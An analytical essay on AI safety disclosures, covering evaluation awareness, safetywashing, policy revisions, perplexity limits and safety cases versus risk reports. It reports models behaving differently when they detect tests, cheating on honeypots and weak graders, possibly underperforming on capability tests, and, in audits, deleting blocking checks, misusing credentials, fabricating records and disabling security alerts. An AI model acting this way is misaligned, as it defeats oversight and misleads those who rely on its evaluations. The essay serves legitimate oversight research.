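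Transparency is one of six topics under risk governance, along with decision-making, advisory functions, audit, board oversight and risk culture. The researchers scored what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company earns credit for transparency by committing to disclose information. The score doesn't measure the quality of the disclosures in its system cards, and a company that promised extensive disclosure but published cards with little detail would still score well.

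The researchers acknowledge this limit and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their results are also dated, because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study. The scores are best read as evidence that frameworks at the end of 2025 were too vague to hold companies to, and are much weaker evidence about which company is safest.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only disclosures that gave a specific safety result for a named model, such as the result of a test for jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety.

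By that definition, 31 releases (3.6%) had a published result, and only 9 (1.1%) had one at or before launch, as The Indian Express reported. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific result. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

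The companies may have tested many of these models privately, so the count measures disclosure rather than testing. It also treats every release alike. Because it goes back to 2021, it includes models far too weak to help with a cyberattack, and a company that releases dozens of small variants will score worse than one that releases a single large model with a card. The finding about frontier text models avoids that problem and is more worrying, because dangerous-capability tests matter most for those models.

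SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish cards for some of their major releases, so they would probably do better, but measuring the difference would require applying the same definition to all their models, including minor ones. Even then, Astra's ExploitBench score and a refusal rate with no threshold would count as equally good disclosures under that definition.

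## Why do published safety numbers lose credibility?

A developer can measure a safety number carefully and report it accurately, yet still give readers little reason to believe the claim based on it. This can happen even when the sample is large enough and the developer, unlike Cruise, leaves out no important facts. The model may recognise the test, or the score may rise without any safety work. The company may rewrite the rule that attached consequences to the number. Outsiders may have no way to repeat the measurement, and customers may use a different system from the one tested.

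### Tests that the model recognises

A behaviour test predicts what a model will do for customers only if the model treats the test like real work. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental run, judging by the model's written reasoning. Six months later, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

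A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, a honeypot, which is a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

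Suppose a model cheats at a rate of *c*₀ when it suspects nothing and *c*₁ when it believes it is in a test. It has that belief in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real tasks. If nothing else differs,

cheating rate in tests − cheating rate in use = (*a* − *b*)(*c*₁ − *c*₀).

Suppose the model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real tasks. It would then cheat in about 12% of test runs and 33% of real tasks, and a company could publish the 12% in good faith.

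Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings or restrictions in the middle of long tasks, both in a test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real tasks.

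The gap seems to depend on the model's guess about the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. A model could mistake a genuine warning for an injected instruction and ignore it, which would be the right response to an actual injection.

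Hsu and Arnesen then told models different things about the test. Only mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The extra line may have affected Fable 5.2 so much because it mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark.

A reader therefore can't assume that a model's awareness of being tested always makes it look better, or correct for that awareness without data from real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and real use. The study matched tests to real tasks only approximately and covered only six models, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

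One worry about capability tests is that a model will hold back. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all depend on such tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. But the groups ran different tests, and another outside group, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Ordinary differences between tests could explain much of the discrepancy.

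Measurements of how often models recognise tests are hard to trust because researchers often count what the model writes down. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo found remarks about testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised just as many and written about it less. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already recognising tests without saying so.

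A model can also score well on a published test because it trained on similar ones. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its grading, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may have recognized the honeypots as tests, or it may have trained on similar ones. Either way, the 10% figure is a poor guide to how the model behaves on ordinary tasks.

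*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that each generation of models is more aware of being tested. Stronger models notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and contrived obstacles, and they can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations. A test that seems realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next.

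Using several methods is the best defence available because they fail in different ways. OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records, which shows that such behaviour can happen. A clean audit is weaker evidence, since the model may have recognised the auditor. Monitoring real use largely avoids that problem, but some of the evidence comes only after release.

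Pachocki expects current auditing methods to degrade further, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes OpenAI's agreement to let an outside evaluator spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can improve simply because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined each of dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into a single score, *c*, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between *c* and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. If the correlation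 is close to 1, ranking the models by safety gives almost the same order as ranking them by capability.

Scores on many benchmarks correlated highly with model capability, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. More capable models tended to get worse safety scores on some other benchmarks, such as those that test for knowledge useful for making weapons.

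When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, it is hard to credit safety work for a better score. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a benchmark where its old one scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one score 79 on average, only about one of those ten points could be due to work the company did specifically for safety.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later study that Ren co-authored, measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so an accuracy score that rises with model size isn't evidence that larger models lie less.

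Anthropic's more recent figures are harder to interpret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may really behave better, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that growing awareness of tests complicates that interpretation. Fable 5.2, which scored best, is also the model that cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

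A safety benchmark can be worth keeping even if its scores correlate with capability. A chatbot that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for the person asking. Its score supports the claim that it is safer, but not that safety research is keeping up with capability.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

A developer can also change the rule that connects a number to a decision. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before it had a model that might reach it.

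In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Obsolete's news report *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had never finished defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also originally promised "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the policy still lacked them.

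Anthropic has a reasonable defence on the substance. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 needed them, so the deadline had arguably not arrived. By its own account, it had also changed the system seven months before the release. Its disclosure is harder to defend, because the main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed. Readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from the same page to find out.

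The February 2026 revision went further by removing Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now commits to holding back only while it is in the lead. The new policy also replaces much of the system of levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. It lists what Anthropic will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

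Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now both makes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough. He thinks the levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise. He also says many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

An argument written for a particular model could be better than a fixed level, as advocates of safety cases assume. But to make it as binding as the old rule, Anthropic would need to state in advance what evidence would make the argument fail, or let someone else decide.

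A revision is legitimate learning if the company has evidence that the old rule measured the wrong thing, makes the change before it knows which decisions will be affected, and publishes what the old rule would have required. Replacing a test that every model now passes would meet this standard. The ASL-4 revision does fairly well on timing and badly on disclosure. The change to the pause pledge is almost the reverse. Anthropic gave its reasons openly, but they concern its competitors rather than anything it had learned about measuring risk, and it already had competitors in 2023. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do little good, but the new policy does not support any claim about its models that depended on the pledge.

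### Perplexity as a shared limit

A precise number can be nearly impossible for outsiders to check, as the proposal to base capability limits partly on perplexity shows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the logarithm of perplexity, or loss, for OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

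The loss is the average of −ln *pᵢ* from the perplexity formula in the previous section. A loss of 0.99 therefore means a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct next piece of text, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's perplexity measurement because it uses the company's internal code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. The advantage of private text is that other people's copies can't leak into the training data. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of this text, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of the published curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

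The loss also depends on how the software cuts text into pieces. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *pᵢ* is 900 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 900 longer ones, their losses are 0.90 and 1.00. OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the problem, but companies would still have to agree on the text.

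Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't count gains from reasoning. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, adds that it doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same change would remove only 13%. Reaching a limit set at 0.70 could therefore take a small improvement or a very large one.

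Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
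| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable model in the table. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it. If pretraining loss were limited, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks could teach models to chase scores. He would rather combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

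Veličković, Barbero and colleagues questioned the metric on mathematical grounds before Pachocki's proposal. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), they prove that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models, because a model can be confident and wrong. They don't show how often this happens, so their result is a reason not to treat low perplexity as proof of accuracy, but not a reason to ignore a long trend.

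Supporters have a good case for publishing the numbers anyway. Mowshowitz argues that changes between a company's successive models matter more at first than comparisons between companies, and that OpenAI gave away commercially valuable information. Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

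The curves are therefore useful evidence of how fast each company's pretraining is improving, but a poor basis for a limit that applies to both companies. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Before anyone sets a limit, someone would need to measure every company's models on the same private text.

### The tested model and the product

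A developer can run a repeatable test on a system that customers never use. Developers save many snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep changing the model until shortly before release. For example, Apollo's figure of 43% for GPT-5.5 came from a checkpoint, so the drop to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol may not match the change between the two products.

Safeguards can also change after a test. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol, OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A jailbreak score from before that adjustment would apply to versions that nobody outside OpenAI received.

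Customers don't all get the same safeguards either. Mowshowitz, citing the system card, reports that OpenAI planned to give a small group of approved users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. A refusal rate for the standard product would overstate how often the model refuses those users' requests.

A model with tools can fail in ways that a plain chatbot can't. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. A chat-only test could not have revealed this problem, however many questions it contained.

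Developers may not be able to test every combination of version, safeguards and tools, but they only need to test the combinations that suit their claims. To support a claim that a model can't do serious harm, they should test it with safeguards off, as in the ExploitBench test, and with the best tools available. To support a claim that the safeguards work, they should test the release version with the safeguards and tools that customers will have, and repeat the test for any group with looser restrictions.

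### Questions to ask about a published number

If a company leaves one of these questions unanswered, readers should rely on the number less.

- What claim does the number support, and what result would have made the company give up that claim?
- Could the model tell that it was in a test, and has anyone compared its behaviour there with its behaviour in real use?
- Would an equally capable model have scored as well without any extra safety work?
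- Has the company changed the test, the threshold or the promised response since it last published the number? If so, what would the old rule have required?
- Can anyone outside the company repeat the measurement, and do other companies use the same data and units?
- Did the test use the same version, safeguards and tools as the product that people have?

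## How much of the safety case should be public?

Outsiders can seldom judge a safety number unless the company also publishes some of the reasoning and evidence behind it. Researchers disagree about what companies should release. Some want companies to write and share a safety case, some want a risk report that argues for no particular conclusion, and others want the evidence itself, in enough detail for outside scientists to interpret it. Supporters of all three accept that companies will have to redact some material.

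### The safety case and the burden of proof

If a developer has to show that its system is safe enough, a gap in its argument counts against it only if somebody can see the gap. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to share their safety cases outside the company, above all with governments. They also want developers to promise not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They ask developers only to consider releasing a public version, redacted if necessary.

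Buhl and colleagues' own analysis gives some reason to make more of the safety case public. They concede that when a case is long, technical and partly confidential, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the regulator reviewed it properly. The review involves so much judgement that a weak case may pass, and a regulator that relies on the industry for information may favour it unduly. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their review guidance and explain individual decisions. The public could then check the regulator's work to some extent, but anyone who disagreed with a decision would still be unable to see the developer's argument.

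A published case also has to be worth reading. Feakins and colleagues think most work on AI safety cases falls short because it tries to justify a model that the developer has already finished. They note that aircraft makers argue a plane is safe by citing decisions throughout the design that made harm less likely, rather than the lack of crashes in testing. An AI developer would similarly start by listing hazards, then remove the ones it can, reduce the others, and record what risk remains and who accepted it.

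Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer can't remove every relevant document from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Someone in charge then accepts the remaining risk, including side effects of the training such as a greater tendency to flatter users. Feakins and colleagues discuss what makes a safety case sound rather than who should read it. But from a public list of hazards and accepted risks, readers would learn what the company knew and which risks it accepted, which they can't learn from a test score.

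### Risk reports

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes the main alternative. He wants each company to publish a risk report with the evidence for and against current and near-term catastrophic risk. The report would cover whether the company kept its commitments, as well as model misbehavior, security incidents, and mistakes that could do more damage later if uncorrected. It would also include interviews with staff about the risks they expect, and identify risks that the company has too little evidence to rule out. The company wouldn't have to say how large the risk is, but it should give readers all the significant information they need to estimate it.

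Greenblatt objects to safety cases partly because he thinks researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is, and that their employer will want the case to make the company look good. He accepts that a company could also press the writers of a risk report to play down bad news, but the writers' stated job would be to find the strongest arguments on each side.

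He also expects that a company unable to write a good case would carry on anyway. An offshore oil operator can't legally run an installation without an accepted safety case. A company that would proceed whatever its case concluded has much less reason to make that case rigorous.

Greenblatt considers the objection that risk reports relieve companies of the burden of proving safety. Evidence about powerful AI will be sparse, and companies can hide whatever looks bad or avoid looking for it. If the public expects evidence of danger and sees little, people may conclude that it is fine for a company to go ahead, whereas they may conclude that it should stop if they expect a safety case and the company can't write one.

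He agrees that the burden should be on developers and that people should object when they can't meet it. But he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that saying "that safety case was poorly done" would persuade anyone to take strong action. He would prefer developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. Developers might also write a safety case to include in the risk report, where other people would criticise it. This seems the best part of his proposal, because developers would still have to make their argument, but the report's writers wouldn't have to defend it.

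Outsiders currently have trouble telling whether a company could write a good safety case. As Greenblatt notes, the company may have stronger models in-house, and outsiders know too little about how the models were trained to be confident that they aren't deliberately underperforming on tests. So when someone claims that "nobody can show this model is safe," the reason may be that the model is dangerous or just that the company is secretive.

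Full risk reports with outside review would be expensive. Greenblatt is sympathetic to requiring them only once AI can substantially speed up AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, with trial versions well before then. AI may be close to that point or already past it. Anthropic said in 2026 that staff using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive, though a fourfold gain in staff productivity doesn't make the whole field progress four times as fast.

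Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising "paper safety", whereas a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development and so should already contain much of what he wants in a risk report. They are right about how safety engineers are supposed to work, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do in practice, and the Nimrod is the best-known evidence on that.

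### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

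According to the review, BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without having read BAE's reports.

The Nimrod case supports Greenblatt's worry about bias. The safety case could go wrong without anyone knowingly hiding a danger, because its writers started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. But the file also showed that most of the hazards were unresolved, which was evidence against that conclusion. A reader with a reason to object could have seen this from a one-page list. Buhl and colleagues cite the Nimrod review as part of their evidence that safety cases need a capable reviewer, without whom errors and confirmation bias can do serious damage. The ministry could not have published the technical details of a military aircraft's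 weaknesses, but it could have told far more people how many hazards were still open.

Haddon-Cave's remedy was close to Greenblatt's. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would look for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They also criticise AI researchers for wanting regulators to review a risk case alongside the safety case, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. That history is a weak reason not to combine them. A regulator who reads the best argument on each side is less likely to repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod than one who reads only the developer's argument.

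One accident can show that having a document, a contractor and an independent adviser doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked for the danger, but it can't show how often safety cases go wrong.

### Evidence that others can interpret

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety cases. She focuses on loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human control. She writes that companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that no company has published claims that cover all the important questions. She also doubts the scores on alignment tests, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

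She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and devising ways to test them. They would then publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers would need to trust their honesty but not their judgement.

Cotra expects several groups to benefit if companies publish more of the safety case. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what each one publishes, because it is socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join the discussion about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face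 incident, which included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

Supporters of safety cases could answer that writing one helps make vague claims precise. Buhl and colleagues similarly tell developers not to wait for an agreed method, because writing early cases will probably be essential to finding one. Cotra's view seems more realistic about the present, since a developer can't support a precise claim about deception if nobody can measure deception well. But publishing evidence alone doesn't commit a company to anything, since it could release 10,000 test records without ever saying what result would make it stop.

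In a hypothetical example, a company has AI agents write code for its next model and uses a monitor to catch agents that tamper with their own logs. Testers plant 60 tampering attempts, and the monitor catches 57.

- **Safety case.** The company claims that the monitor catches at least 95% of attempts. The observed rate is exactly 95%, but with only 60 attempts the 95% lower bound is about 88%, so the test doesn't support the claim. A biased author could solve this problem by changing the claim to 85%.
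- **Risk report.** The company reports the three misses, along with an engineer's worry that real agents now work for much longer than they did in the test. It doesn't have to say whether 95% is good enough.
- **Published evidence.** A researcher elsewhere reads the test records and notices that only four attempts happened in tasks lasting more than ten hours. The monitor missed three of those four.

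Readers can find the most serious problem in the published evidence, but they can learn how good the monitor has to be only from the safety case. A risk report would give them both if it included a safety case that had already faced criticism, along with as much of the evidence as the company can safely release.

### Reasons to withhold

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be transparent about how they manage risk unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applied these criteria to eight kinds of information that a company could share before it trains a model.

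Belfield's clearest example of disclosure that could help attackers is computer security. A company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which precautions it has taken and what level of attack they can withstand. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Attackers gain little from knowing that a chatbot has a filter, because they find that out as soon as it blocks them, but they could gain a lot from the filter's rules or a list of prompts that defeat it. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, publishing it is much less dangerous, so a delay is often better than permanent secrecy.

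Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model as well as a human adversary. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published account of how a monitor works might end up in the training data of the next model it has to monitor.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for redacting a safety case than companies sometimes suggest. Greenblatt would let companies redact intellectual property mainly where it has little to do with risk, and would have them flag any redaction that hides something important. Belfield notes that companies call their training data commercially sensitive, but that critics suspect some of them of wanting to hide copyrighted material from people who might sue. Readers can't tell from a redaction alone which reason applies.

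Some facts are useful to governments and rivals for the same reason. Belfield points out that a training run's length, computing power, data and expected capability should be consistent with one another, so a government can compare them and ask questions if they aren't. Suppose a company says it will use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the company uses 40% of that capacity, the total is

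100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

If the company had announced only 10²⁶, the government would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time. But a competitor could do the same calculation to estimate the company's costs and how strong its next model will be. For five of his eight items, including the dates and computing power of a run, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. The Seoul test therefore leaves the hardest decisions to the companies that made the promise.

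Publication could also speed up a race between AI companies. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. But Cotra wants companies to copy what they read about each other. The two views are compatible if companies publish their safety methods in detail and their progress in less detail, although some information is about both. For example, a figure for how much AI speeds up a company's research is useful to the public, but competitors can also use it to judge how far behind they are.

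### Why a company might stop looking

A duty to publish bad news can discourage a company from finding any. Suppose a test costs *c* to run and has a probability *p* of revealing a problem. Finding the problem is worth *V* to the company, because it can fix it, but publishing the result costs *D* in bad publicity. The company gains from running the test only if

*p*(*V* − *D*) > *c*.

If bad publicity about a problem would cost a company more than fixing the problem is worth, the company does better not to test for it, however cheap the test is. The more likely the test is to find a problem, the more reason the company has to avoid it.

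A rule can change this by penalizing the company for a missing test. If the penalty is *N*, the condition becomes *p*(*V* − *D*) + *N* > *c*. An enforced burden of proof has this effect, because a claim without a test has no support and the company may not be able to go ahead. Evidence transparency on its own adds no such penalty, since a company can't publish the results of a test it never ran. Greenblatt's risk report falls in between, because it would list the risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

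Greenblatt expects safety cases to make staff less likely to look for evidence of risk. He may be right where the company approves its own case, since *N* is then close to zero. He also worries that the company may share less information internally if an outsider sits among the staff and puts whatever they hear into a public report. That is a good reason to keep early drafts and candid discussions private, but not the resulting findings.

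### The "proprietary information" exception

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk, including sharing safety cases. Multiple experts said sharing them could improve transparency, accountability and oversight. Several feared companies would abuse an exception for "proprietary information" to avoid full disclosure, and some thought safety cases could become a box-ticking exercise.

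Uuk and colleagues told the experts to imagine each measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. Some experts still feared abuse. A couple suggested combining safety cases with outside audits or attempts to break the system.

Support for sharing safety cases was limited. About 7% of the experts, or roughly five people, called it technically infeasible, the third-highest percentage for any of the 27 measures. It also scored relatively low on effectiveness. Incident reporting scored much higher: 70–91% of the experts agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry. The published definition of sharing safety cases also repeats the definition of a different measure, on disclosing how a company makes important decisions, so it isn't clear what the experts were rating. The survey is therefore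 better evidence of which problems to expect than of how many experts want companies to share safety cases.

A company can make the exception harder to abuse by publishing its redaction rules in advance, as Greenblatt recommends. It could also label each redaction with the reason and the claim it affects. From a label such as "Removed: the settings of a safeguard, which support claim 4.2", readers would learn that they can't check that claim for themselves, without learning the settings.

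### Redacted reactor designs

Britain's nuclear industry already publishes safety arguments with parts removed. A company that wants to build a new type of reactor can submit the design to the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators, usually before it has a site licence. The company publishes its safety submission online, leaving out commercially confidential and security-sensitive material, and invites and answers public comments. The regulators see the full version and publish their own assessments.

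Engineers outside the company can read why it believes the reactor will shut down safely. The redactions remove details that might help a saboteur or a competitor but keep most of the argument. This is strong evidence that a company can publish the structure of a safety case in a dangerous and secretive industry.

The practice works partly because the regulators read what the public can't, and can refuse to approve the design. It is also slow. The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, took from January 2017 to February 2022, far longer than the life of most AI models. AI models, unlike reactors, can also learn from documents about their own safety systems. An AI developer would therefore need to move faster and withhold more about its monitoring, but neither difference is a reason to withhold the claims or the argument.

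### Going through the case part by part

The nuclear practice, together with the proposals of Belfield and Charnock and colleagues, suggests a division like this one:

| Part of the case | Public | Regulator or evaluator, in confidence | May stay internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model version, users, active safeguards, and changes that would require a new case | Unreleased models and versions with fewer restrictions | Design details that no claim depends on |
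| Claims and thresholds | Every claim, including those without a number | Alarm settings that an attacker could stay below | Nothing |
| Argument | How each claim supports the one above it | Steps that describe a practical route to mass harm | Early drafts |
| Assumptions | What the company takes for granted, and what would prove it wrong | Intelligence about particular attackers | Nothing |
| Test results | Scores, sample sizes, failures, uncertainty and methods | Dangerous prompts and answers, and weaknesses not yet fixed | Customers' private data |
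| Hazards and remaining risks | Each hazard, its status, and the job title of the person who accepted it | Technical details of hazards still open | Nothing |
| Safeguards and security | What kinds exist, and whether testers got past them | How they work, and the level of attack they can withstand | Passwords and keys |
| Incidents and dissent | What happened, what the company changed, and the main objections from staff | Full logs and the objections in full | Names of the staff involved |

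Claims and thresholds should be public because the rest of the safety case means little without them. Publishing them also carries little risk, since they seldom reveal how a model works. Public thresholds are meant to let critics point out when a company misses them. A company might object to that criticism, but avoiding embarrassment is not among the exceptions to disclosure that companies agreed to in Seoul.

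Deciding which test results to publish takes more care. A company can nearly always publish the number of attempts and failures, but it should never publish a working recipe for a weapon. For the many results in between, it can often publish a harmless sample. In the invented monitoring test, for example, readers could have found the problem from the length of each task and whether the monitor caught the agent, without seeing any of the agents' code.

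Regulators and evaluators matter most for safeguards, because the details that would convince an expert are often the ones an attacker wants. The public version can at least give the result of an outside attack and how much effort it took. How much access evaluators need and who decides what they can publish are separate questions.

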